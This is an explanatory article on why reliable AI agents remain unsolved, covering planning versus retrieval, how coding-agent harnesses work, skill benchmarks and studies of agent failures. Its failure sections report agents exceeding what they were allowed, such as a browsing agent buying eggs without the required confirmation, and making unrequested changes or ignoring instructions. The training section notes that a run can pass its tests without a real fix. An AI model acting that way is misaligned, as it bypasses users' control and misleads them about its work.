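# Why reliable AI agents remain unsolved, and what current agents take from retrieval and training

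## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. Companies offer agents that write software, handle customers' requests, search the web and make bookings. Agents' average scores on standard tests have risen quickly, yet many still fail in ordinary use. One explanation is that today's agents work by recombining behaviour the model learned in training with text that software fetches at run time, that this recombination is not general planning, and that nobody has a method for building agents people can rely on. Different researchers hold different parts of this explanation.

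Whether that explanation is right depends a good deal on what "planning", "retrieval" and "reliable" mean, and people use all of these words loosely.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Most then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the model can get information specific to a task only through its context, the text it can read when it produces its next output.

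A model on its own only outputs text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and manages its context. Suppose a user asks for a ticket to Paris. The model outputs a request to search a timetable, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model outputs another request, perhaps to buy a seat. A trajectory is the full sequence of outputs, actions and results in one run.

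None of this settles how the model arrives at its next action, but some definitions of an agent include an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, among other things, "make plans to achieve goals" with little or no human oversight. That definition is sensible for people who manage risks, but it assumes that the model makes plans, which is the point in dispute.

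A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what an agent has seen so far in a run (the history *h*) to its next action, *a* = π(*h*). In a language-model agent, the trained model is the policy. A table of stored answers would also be a policy, and so would a chess program that looks twenty moves ahead, so the term applies whether or not anything inside the agent plans.

### Planning, and a trip to Paris

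Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal by working out what each action would do. This requires a world model, the component that predicts the effects of actions. Yann LeCun, the New York University computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has done most to popularise the term. In an April 2026 talk, he defined a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

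The world model is a function *f*, where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Planning from a starting state *s*₀ means searching for actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ such that applying *f* to each in turn leads to a state that meets the goal. Planning is general to the extent that this search works for goals and combinations of actions unlike any in the system's training.

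Suppose a traveller in London must be at a meeting in Paris at 3 p.m., and two AI agents can book the trip.

One agent adapts a remembered itinerary. Its training text contained thousands of accounts of this journey, most of which describe a morning train to the Gare du Nord, the metro to the meeting and a hotel nearby. The agent fills in the date, name and address and starts booking. The other agent predicts what each step would lead to. It starts from the state "London, eight o'clock, £300", considers the half-past-nine train, and predicts the state "Gare du Nord, before one o'clock, £180". It continues from there until it has a sequence of steps that reaches the meeting on time. Both agents book the same train and hotel, so their receipts don't show which method each one used.

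Then the operator cancels the train.

The agent with the remembered itinerary may cope well with a cancelled train, because cancellations are common, people write about them, and the usual advice is to take the next train. But if the agent follows that advice without checking the new arrival time against the appointment, the traveller will be fine if the train reaches Paris at half past two and miss the meeting if it arrives at half past three. Or the agent may recall that people fly when the trains stop, book a flight to Orly, and leave the metro directions from the Gare du Nord unchanged.

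The agent that works out consequences removes the cancelled train from its possible actions and searches again from the present state. It predicts that the next train will arrive too late and rejects that option. It predicts that a flight will arrive in time but at a different place, so it replaces the later steps that depended on arriving at the station. If its world model leaves out the queue at airport security, an otherwise sound plan can make the traveller miss the flight.

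An unusual combination of problems separates the two agents more cleanly than a common mishap such as a cancelled train, which the training text covers. For example, few remembered itineraries would fit a strike that closes both the rail tunnel and the airports on the day the traveller has lost a passport.

LeCun often uses a trip to Paris to explain hierarchical planning, which means planning roughly at the top, filling in detail below, and replanning along the way. In a 2024 conversation (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he started from his office in New York and divided the journey into getting to the airport and catching a plane. He then divided getting to the airport into finding a taxi, reaching the street, taking the lift and standing up from his chair. He said nobody could plan the whole journey at the level of muscle movements, because it would take too much computation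 and the traveller does not yet know the traffic.

He conceded in the same conversation that people learn most of their plans too, by watching others carry them out or being told how. A person who had never heard of aeroplanes would probably not work out how to get from New York to Paris. So adapting a remembered plan doesn't make a person or a machine stupid. The important question is what else an agent can do when no remembered plan fits.

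Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, makes a related distinction between planning knowledge and an executable plan in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Planning knowledge covers which actions exist, what each requires and changes, and the standard recipes for combining them. An executable plan puts that knowledge together so that the steps do not interfere with one another. A travel plan would fail, for example, if the train ticket used up the money needed for the hotel. Kambhampati gives the example of people who bought travel guidebooks generated with language models, mistook them for usable plans, and were disappointed.

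Researchers agree less about the internal structure of a world model. LeCun wants a neural network that learns an abstract representation of the world and makes predictions in it. In his January 2026 post *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but thinks this would be another opaque network. He thinks a world model has to hold explicit, structured knowledge of time, space, causality, people and objects that a system can look up directly and reason from. The definition above, a component that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, covers both.

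### Two senses of "retrieval"

People who say that agents rely on retrieval may mean either of two quite different things.

Explicit retrieval means loading stored text into the context at run time, such as documents, notes from an earlier session, instructions, or today's timetable. The harness fetches this text from outside the model. An engineer can see in the log which timetable the agent read and whether it was the current one.

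Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for how a language model internally reconstructs a likely continuation, word by word, from patterns in its training data. Unlike a database, which returns its indexed records exactly, the model has no guarantee of reproducing any stored answer whole. He attributes both the inventiveness of these models and their fabrications to this mixing and matching. When the agent in the example outputs "take the next train", the advice is a blend of many documents, so there is no single source to open.

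Engineers build agents to use explicit retrieval, which is not evidence for or against planning. Even a careful planner has to look up the timetable to know the present state. The claim that agents rely on approximate retrieval is a disputed theory about what trained models do. Problems with the two kinds of retrieval also need different repairs. If the agent read last year's timetable, an engineer can supply this year's. If it blended two itineraries into a connection that does not exist, a better document may help, but the agent will read that document using the same process that produced the error.

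LeCun's remarks about retrieval belong with the second sense, since they are not about document search. In an interview in Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he said that language models accumulate and retrieve declarative knowledge, meaning knowledge of facts that one can state. DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, a Romanian account of a BBC interview from July 2026, reports a similar remark, that the models accumulate knowledge and reproduce it without a deep understanding.

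### Capability and reliability

Capability is an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks. Reliability is whether the agent behaves consistently from run to run, withstands small changes such as a reworded request, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures mild. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this division from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

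Two hypothetical booking agents each complete 90 trips out of 100, so their capability is the same. The first fails on every trip that involves a ferry and reports each time that it could not finish. The second fails on ten unrelated trips but reports success on all of them, including one for which it bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. A travel agency could use the first agent right away and send ferry bookings to a person, but someone would have to check all 100 of the second agent's trips. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an unpredictable agent like the second may still be a useful assistant, since a human reviews its output, but is unacceptable working on its own.

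### Three claims in one

With these terms in place, the explanation at the start comes apart into three claims:

- Present agents act by recombining trained behaviour and fetched text.
- Recombining trained behaviour and fetched text is not general planning.
- Nobody has a method that yields reliable agents.

Any one of these three claims could be true with the other two false, though people tend to assert them together, as if each followed from the one before.

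Even if agents only recombine known pieces, that might still amount to general planning when the pieces are small enough. A person who assembles a new route from known trains, ferries and buses is also recombining. And a company might already know how to make such agents reliable, by limiting them to well-documented trips and checking every booking before payment.

Recombination could fall short of general planning even if no current agent worked that way. Reinforcement learning might instead have produced models that compare the consequences of their options internally, and engineers might have learned how to make those models dependable.

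Finally, an agent can plan and still be unreliable, because timetables contain errors, tools fail halfway through a purchase, users don't say everything they want, and the same model can take different paths on identical requests. So it could be true that nobody can build a reliable agent even if today's agents planned by predicting consequences and recombination were another good way to plan.

The claims also need different evidence. Showing that agents recombine requires experiments that distinguish memory from computation, which is hard when the training data is so large. Whether recombination counts as general planning depends partly on how one defines "general". A single working method would refute the claim that no method currently exists, but even a long list of failures could not prove it. That claim also needs a stated scope, because a method for reliable rail bookings may exist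 long before one for reliable agents in general.

### Who says what

LeCun comes closest to making the whole claim. In the talk at Brown University, he said that hardly any of today's agentic systems can predict the consequences of their actions, and that choosing actions without such predictions is a very bad approach. At Davos in January 2026, he asked how a system could plan a sequence of actions without predicting what they lead to, according to the Indian Express article *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*. He is denying that agents plan, but he is not quite saying that nobody knows how to make them reliable, because he thinks he knows the direction. He told Gamble that predicting the consequences of actions is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". His company, AMI Labs, is building such systems, so he has a commercial stake in being right.

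When LeCun said "Nobody really knows how to do this in AI" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he was talking about hierarchical planning, and in particular how to train a system to learn the levels of description that such planning needs. Out of context, the remark sounds like the claim that no method exists. A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), describes his new H-JEPA as the first complete, reproducible implementation of the layered design he proposed in 2022.

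Kambhampati asserts that language models do approximate retrieval, and that this is not planning. He wrote more about models than about agents, and he tested GPT-3 through GPT-4, which are now old. He is more hopeful about method than the package allows, since he holds that a language model paired with a sound external verifier, a program that checks whether a plan is correct, can produce plans guaranteed to be correct. Rabanser and colleagues report that two years of gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models. This finding bears only on the claim about method, and their case does not rely on either claim about planning.

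Researchers hold four views on what makes agents unreliable and how to fix it. LeCun argues that an agent must use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. Kambhampati argues that language models recall plausible plans instead of making them, so something outside the model has to check the result. Others hold that training on a large enough scale, over enough kinds of task, produces general agents without any new architecture. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a property that developers must measure and engineer for separately, however the model works internally.

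## How current agent products work

All four views concern the same kind of product, and its developers have published much about how it works. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both coding agents, each a harness built around a language model.

### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a programmer who opens a terminal in a project folder and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the file that handles logins. OpenAI's Codex runs much the same loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, sets out the text that Codex's model receives at each point.

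The harness puts a lot of other text before the programmer's six-word request. In Codex, this text includes general instructions for the particular model, a definition of every tool, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. A tool definition is text that gives the tool's name (such as `shell`), describes in a sentence what it does, and lists the inputs it accepts. For `shell`, these include a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

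The model first outputs a structured request that names the tool `shell` and supplies the command `npm test`, which runs the tests in a typical JavaScript project. The command has not run yet, because the model has only produced text in a format that the harness can recognise.

The harness parses the request and checks it against the user's permissions. Claude Code can approve a tool automatically, block it or ask the user. If the request is denied, the harness returns a rejection message in place of the result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Here the command is allowed, so the harness runs it, captures the terminal output, which shows three failures, and appends that output to the context with an identifier that links it to the request.

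Then the harness calls the model again on the whole text. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the total text it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation as long as the new text begins with the old text unchanged. So when something changes partway through, such as the current folder, Codex adds a message at the end where possible instead of editing the earlier text.

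In its second output, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness reads both from disk. In its third, the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and another request to run the tests. The harness saves the changed file and runs the tests, and all three pass. Finally, the model outputs a sentence saying it has fixed the bug and makes no tool request, and the run ends.

The run ends because the last output contained no tool request. The harness does not use the test results to determine when to stop, so the same closing sentence after a failed test would have ended the run too. Anthropic's software labels such a run "success", which means that it finished without crashing or hitting a limit. Developers who want a stronger guarantee have to add one, for example by attaching a program that checks the work when the agent finishes. They can also cap the number of rounds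 or the cost, neither of which is capped by default. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this run before the edit.

### What the harness fetches

Reading the test output and the two files is explicit retrieval in its simplest form. The model's training data did not contain them in their present state, and the agent could not have fixed the bug without them. Claude Code's model can search for files by name or content, search the web, and open web pages. Codex also has a web search tool. In each case, the model outputs the query and ordinary software finds the text.

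Other text loads without any request. A programmer can keep a file called CLAUDE.md in the project, with instructions such as "Run `npm test` before committing", and Claude Code loads it at the start of every session. Many projects keep a similar file for other coding agents, called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code can use that too. Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files use more context and the model follows them less well. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one.

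Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are only advice to the model. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells users to write a hook, a small program that runs before the tool does, if they need to block an action regardless of what the model outputs. Telling the model not to delete the database makes deletion less likely, but a hook that rejects the command prevents it, provided the hook recognises every form the command can take.

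Memory works through notes as well. As the programmer corrects it, Claude Code's model writes short notes to a file, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, into each new session. The model itself doesn't change, so an agent that seems to have learned a programmer's preferences is reading them from the top of its context. The harness will keep loading a wrong note into new sessions until somebody deletes it.

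#### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in a tax form or preparing a software release. It contains a main file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The main instructions load only when the agent uses the skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*.

Claude's skills load in three stages. At startup, only each skill's name and description enter the context, at about 100 tokens per skill. If the model selects a skill, the harness loads its main instructions, which Anthropic puts at under 5,000 tokens. The skill's remaining files stay on disk until the model reads them, and when a script runs, only its output enters the context. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of names and descriptions, whereas loading all the instructions could take up to 250,000.

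This saves space, but the model has to choose a skill based on a description of a sentence or two. The harness fetches the text, and which text the model chooses depends on its training.

#### Summarising a long history

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Several of Anthropic's current models have a limit of 1 million tokens. A run that reads many files and executes many commands can reach this limit, so both harnesses replace older history with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

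Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. The harness then reloads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, but Anthropic says that it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. The harness also restores the instructions of skills in use, shortening long ones and dropping the oldest if there are too many. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost. If the programmer said at nine o'clock that the agent must not change how other files call auth.ts, and the summary left this out, the agent could break the rule at noon. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* therefore advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

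Early versions of Codex also used a written summary. Codex now sends the conversation to an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace it. One of these items is encrypted, and Bolin writes that it "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". A user who searches the log to learn why the agent forgot a rule can't read this item.

Both products also keep the context small in less drastic ways. Claude Code, for example, can hand a large search to a subagent, which is a second run of the loop with its own context. The main agent receives only the subagent's final answer, so it has to look again for anything the subagent read but left out.

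### What training contributes

None of this would fix a bug unless the model responded to three test failures by opening the right file and changing the right line. It learns to do this in training. Companies publish less about how they train particular models than about their harnesses, but the general methods are well known.

Training starts with predicting human text, including source code, bug reports, tutorials and forum threads in which one person pastes an error message and another replies with a fix. Given an error message and the relevant code, a model that predicts such threads well will assign a high probability to text that looks like a fix.

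Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are complete runs by people or by other models. In this method, called imitation learning, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from everything the demonstrator had seen up to that point. It teaches conventions that ordinary web pages rarely contain, such as the right format for requesting a tool. Demonstrations by skilled people include few of the situations that a model's own mistakes lead to, and this weakness may matter more as tasks get longer.

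Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. Developers build simulated environments, such as thousands of copies of real software projects that each have something broken, and pair each environment with a program that checks the result. The model attempts the task, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (written together as θ), which are the numbers that determine its outputs.

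The adjustment follows the policy gradient:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ (*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ ; θ) ]

*J*(θ) is the average reward the model earns with parameters θ, and ∇*J*(θ) is the direction of parameter change that raises this average fastest. E is an average over runs that the model itself produces, and *R* is the reward for one run. The baseline *b* is typically the average reward for attempts at the same task. The sum is over the actions in a run. For a language model, the policy π gives a probability to every possible action, so π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ ; θ) is the probability of the action the model took at step *t*, given the history *h*ₜ.

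The model tries the same task many times. Training then makes every action in the better-than-average runs more likely and every action in the worse-than-average runs less likely.

Suppose the model attempts the auth.ts task eight times and passes three times. The baseline is 3/8, or 0.375. Every action in a successful run gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and every action in a failed run gets −0.375. If a successful run included a pointless look at the project's licence, training on that run makes looking at the licence more likely. Over many runs, a pointless action turns up about as often in failures as in comparable successes, so the adjustments roughly cancel. Actions that help turn up more often in the successes, so training makes them more likely overall.

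The reward depends only on what the checker checks. A run that repairs the login code earns 1, but so does a run that only makes the code return the expected answers for those three tests, unless the developers included other tests.

The formula contains rewards and the probabilities of actions, but no prediction of the state that an action leads to. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require an agent to learn a world model, though training might still produce one, since an agent that predicts consequences internally might earn more reward. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell whether the resulting agent plans, or whether rewarded behaviour carries over to unfamiliar tasks, as supporters of large-scale training expect.

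### Where each step comes from

The run on auth.ts now divides into parts with different origins.

| Step | From fetched text | From training | From ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the first context | Instruction files, notes, skill descriptions | Nothing | Finding the files and putting them in order |
| Requesting the tests | The tool's definition, and perhaps a project note with the right command | Starting with the tests, and using the right format | Recognising the request |
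| Running the tests | Three failures | Nothing | Checking permission, running the command, adding the output |
| Opening two files | The contents of both | Selecting these two | Reading the disk |
| Editing auth.ts | The code and the error messages it responds to | Producing this particular change | Saving the file |
| Testing again | Three passes | Checking after an edit | Running the command |
| Stopping | The test result | Writing a closing message | Noticing that there is no tool request |

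A single action can depend on both fetched text and training. If CLAUDE.md had told the agent to run the tests after each edit, the second test run would have come partly from that instruction, but the model would still have needed training to follow it.

Most of the table is easy to explain. An engineer can read the harness code and the log, and it is unsurprising that a model trained on programmers' work begins by running the tests. The edit is harder to explain, because training accounts for where the ability came from but not for how the model uses the code and the error messages to arrive at one change out of the millions it could make.

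Suppose the three failures all involve logins that should have expired, and the edit changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one comparison. The model may have matched the code to the many off-by-one errors in its training data and produced the usual correction. Or it may have predicted what the changed line would return for each failing test, and rejected other edits that would have broken something else. The log would look the same either way, just as the two travel agents had the same receipts for the trip to Paris.

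Codex's logs contain items that look like evidence of planning. The model can produce reasoning text before it acts, and Codex gives it an `update_plan` tool for recording a list of steps. But the same model generates both the reasoning and the list, and it can produce sensible steps by recalling a familiar procedure as easily as by searching through the consequences of possible actions. It is similarly unclear whether recall or search produces the model's other choices, such as which files it opens and when it stops.

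A coding agent can also do a lot without predicting much. It can make a change, run the tests, read the result and try again, so it observes the next state, which a planner would have to predict. Claude Code's file edits are easy to undo because it saves a copy of each file before editing it. Anthropic points out that this doesn't work for actions on remote systems such as databases and live services. An agent buying a train ticket can't buy every ticket to compare them, so it has to predict which one will get the traveller to the meeting. Success at repairing code with a good set of tests is therefore rather weak evidence that an agent can plan.

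### Tests of added skills and memory

Researchers can't directly see how the model produced the edit, but they can change only the fetched text and keep the model, harness and task the same. Most of these experiments concern skills.

The best-known study is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 87 tasks in eight domains, from natural science to office work, and paired each with skills selected by human experts. Every run started in a fresh, isolated environment, and a program checked the result. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness, normally with three runs per task in each condition. On average, the agents passed 33.9% of the time without skills and 50.5% with them.

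All 18 combinations improved with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Good instructions sometimes made up for a weaker model. In the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a pass rate of 44.7% with skills, compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 without them.

To avoid giving the agents the answers, Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained the expected output or the exact commands of the solution, and the task never named the skill to use. Still, a company that installs a few skills would probably gain less than 16.6 points. The researchers discarded tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference, which probably makes the average effect larger than it would be on a random set of tasks. Each agent also had a small bundle of skills chosen for its task. In ordinary use, it would have to find the right skill among all those its owner had installed, and Li and colleagues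 counted about two million skills in public collections.

The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and in mathematics and operations research (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training text contained few examples of the procedure. This fits the idea that today's agents combine trained behaviour with fetched text, such as skills. But their explanation is an interpretation of a ranking with only 5 to 16 tasks per domain, and an agent that planned would also benefit from being told how a laboratory instrument works.

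Agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues had three of the combinations first write skills for a task and then attempt it with only those skills. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 8.1 points lower than it did without skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 11.3 lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness scored 11.5 lower. The logs showed that agents sometimes failed to find the skills when solving the task, wrote skills instead of working on the task, or wrote incorrect instructions with confidence. So a procedure in the context helps only if it contains something correct that the agent would not have used otherwise.

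#### Reusing an earlier run

*EconSkills* (2026) tests an agent on web tasks that use live economic data. It compares three conditions on 100 new variants of these tasks, with three runs each. With no added text, the agent succeeded in 41.0% of runs. With one matching skill extracted in advance, it succeeded in 49.3% and needed fewer steps, 15.7 on average instead of 19.8. With the raw record of one matching run, it succeeded in only 7.0%, although one might expect a full record to help most if agents worked by adapting remembered solutions.

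The agents given a raw record took only about eight steps on average. Many of them may have followed the old run too literally or stopped too soon, but the success rate and step count don't show which. Whatever the reason, the agents did not reliably pick out the reusable part of a long record on their own, and giving them a short skill with that part already extracted helped.

The matching skill didn't help on every run either. In *EconSkills*, giving the agent the skill changed 46 of the 300 runs from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. An imbalance that large would be unlikely if the skill made no difference (p = 0.0031). The skill may not have caused all 21 losses, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical text.

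For now, the evidence that agents benefit from memory built up over weeks of use is much weaker than the evidence that they benefit from a good skill, and less of it comes from controlled tests. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), nearly all the evidence on skills comes from agents that start with no memory and receive a hand-picked skill. The benchmark is designed to compare no skill, a chosen skill and automatic selection from an installed library, each with memory on and off, across four harnesses. The paper describes its first tasks, in materials science and biology, but does not report results.

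#### When skills make agents worse

Adding skills to an agent can raise its average success rate while making it fail at some tasks it could do without them. *The Regression Tax* (2026) reports that adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. One possible cause it identifies is that a skill's short description can change the agent's behaviour even when the agent never loads the instructions.

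Whether a skill helps also depends on the agent using it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) tests skills made for strong agents on weaker ones. In six of eight set-ups, the weaker agents did worse with the original skill than with none. Rewriting the skill for the weaker agent helped in all eight. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, for example, GPT-4.1 mini passed 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the rewritten one. Even an accurate procedure is of limited use to a model that can't carry out its steps, which is one reason better retrieval can't fully replace a better model.

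In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, the closest look at the harm, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in one harness, OpenCode, on tasks from SkillsBench and a second collection of 490 software engineering tasks. They used the skills that came with the tasks and similar ones from two public skill-sharing sites. They looked for pairs of runs on the same task in which one skill led to failure or much greater cost, while a run with no skill or a different one succeeded or cost less. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases and checking the rest by hand, they had 307 pairs.

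The agent failed the task in 125 of these. In the other 182, it passed but used more tokens and more time than in the comparison run, with at least one of the two more than doubling.

Not all 307 cases show that adding a skill made the agent worse, though people sometimes describe them that way. A comparison run with no skill exists for 128 of the 182 costly successes but only 38 of the 125 failures. In the other 87 failures, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another, which shows that the choice of skill mattered but not that the agent would have passed without any. The 307 cases also can't be used to estimate how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues set out to find harmful cases and widened the range of skills to find more of them. They note that curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 tasks in an earlier 84-task version of SkillsBench. The benchmark has changed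 since then, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that results from different versions are not directly comparable.

Dong and colleagues found that few of the 125 failures came from a plainly irrelevant skill. In 86 of them, a skill on the right subject led the agent to omit something the task required or implement it incorrectly. In 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place. For example, a skill for building a search tool might specify one folder for the new code when the project's tests look in another. In another 13, the skill assumed a different software environment.

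Excessive procedure accounted for 114 of the 182 inefficient successes, and in 67 of those the agent did too much checking. A typical skill ends with an instruction to run every test and fix every failure before stopping. This is good advice for a release, but the agent often carried out the whole checklist for a one-line change too, which wasted an hour.

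## How agent systems fail in tests and in use

An unsuitable skill is only one cause of failed runs. To find others, researchers read trajectories, often thousands, and label what went wrong in each. In many failed runs the agent could not do the task, but in some it worked skilfully towards something its operators did not want. The second kind of failure can do more damage, but it does not suggest that the agent cannot plan.

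### What the large studies counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known list of failure types. The researchers studied seven systems in which several agents share a task, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Human experts read 150 trajectories closely and identified 14 types of failure. They agreed well on how to apply these types, with a κ (kappa) of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to label 1,642 trajectories.

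About 44% of the recorded failures were classed as system design problems, such as repeating earlier steps (15.7% of all failures) and disregarding the task's instructions (11.8%). Another 32% were classed as poor coordination between agents, although the most common type in that group, an action that contradicts the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), can happen with a single agent. The rest were checking failures, in which the system stopped too early, skipped the check or approved a wrong result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems probably fail at different rates.

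*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines single agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers collected runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where a program tests the state of the machine after the agent finishes. For each of 1,184 failed runs, the researchers identified the error that settled the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read every run and chose the final labels.

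In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had access to information that would have prevented the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8%, it lacked the knowledge or skill the task needed, and in 9.4% something outside the agent got in the way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that coding agents misuse information more often than they lack the ability to solve the task. The two overlap, because keeping track of what one has read and drawing the right conclusion from it is also an ability, and critics of language models would say it is the one these models lack.

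Agents fail in similar ways in everyday work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 42,800 runs of a coding agent that engineers at Meta used over five weeks. A language model classified the runs and flagged 29.2% of them for at least one kind of misbehaviour. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14.02%, made changes nobody had requested in 6.62% and got stuck in a loop in 5.21%. The researchers required the classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so up to a fifth of the flags may be false, and some flagged runs may still have ended well.

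Runs with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% against 18.69%), but they got stuck in loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%). The rate of tool failures was about 11% with both models.

Any list of failure types depends on where its makers looked for failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on published research and on GitHub, where programmers report and fix software faults, and sorts the failures into 65 types. Of the failures from GitHub, 63% belong to types with no counterpart among Cemri and colleagues' 14 types. A separate check of 50 of these failures, one at a time, put the share at 78%, so the figure also depends on how the matching is done.

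### Misread goals

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 and had them delivered, although OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before a purchase.

Agents also replace the method a user asked for with one of their own. An engineer at Meta told the coding agent to review some code with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode. The agent gathered the changes and read through them itself instead of using the tool, though its review might still have been good.

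Agents sometimes resolve ambiguous instructions badly. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model control a one-armed mobile robot through a small set of actions such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". They asked the robot for "any tool I can use to screw with", and it found a screwdriver and a power drill. The agent chose the screwdriver because it was lighter, although its instructions said the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The arm was about to hit the table when the user pressed the emergency stop.

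The agent handled the rest of the episode well. It checked what had happened, waited until the user released the stop, and switched to the drill when the user said they preferred it.

### Lost and stale information

An agent can lose an instruction when the harness summarises a long history. Cemri and colleagues attributed only 2.8% of failures to lost history, but the systems they studied predate the very long runs that make summaries necessary.

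Information can also go out of date while it is in an agent's context. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes one team's experience with coding agents, lists this among the recurring failures. An agent reads a bug report and the current code, works out a change, and gets approval for it. Meanwhile, somebody edits the same code. The approval now applies to a version that no longer exists, and the agent can't tell this from its context unless it rereads the code.

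Lima and colleagues saw the same thing with their robot. They asked it to move every object to one table, which filled up as the robot worked. Its instructions were to refresh its view of the scene regularly, but it put down a box without looking at the table again. The box landed safely because the table still had plenty of room.

In another experiment, the same agent gathered information before it needed it. It had to carry a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. It was not allowed to put anything on a surface it had not seen, and it could not look at a table while holding the loaded box without tipping the multimeter out. So it had to inspect table 2 before fetching the box, and it did. This looks like planning, since the agent inspected the table first to avoid a problem later. But it is a single demonstration, and the prompt stated the constraint and included worked examples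 of planning. The earlier lapse with the box shows at least that an agent that can look ahead in one task may not do so in the next.

### Plans that agents declare and do not follow

Many agents write out a plan before they begin. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents follow these plans. They tested three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B) on four benchmarks: one with simulated household tasks, two with tasks on websites and one with repairs to real software.

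The model first chose a type of plan and wrote the plan out. The researchers then put the plan into the context of an ordinary agent loop, where the agent was free to depart from it. Afterwards, a program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as followed only if the agent had carried out every step the program could match, in the plan's order. Extra actions between steps were allowed.

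Oota and colleagues report that agents kept their plans in about 22–45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, though their detailed results include a lower figure of 12.1% for Gemma on software repair. On the remaining benchmark, a set of web tasks called WebArena, the three models kept 42–68% of their plans.

Long plans fared worst. On the other web benchmark, Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. Scores would fall with length even if every step were equally reliable, because one failed step fails the whole plan. But an agent that carries out each step 90% of the time would complete 73% of three-step plans (0.9³) and 31% of eleven-step plans (0.9¹¹), a smaller drop than DeepSeek's.

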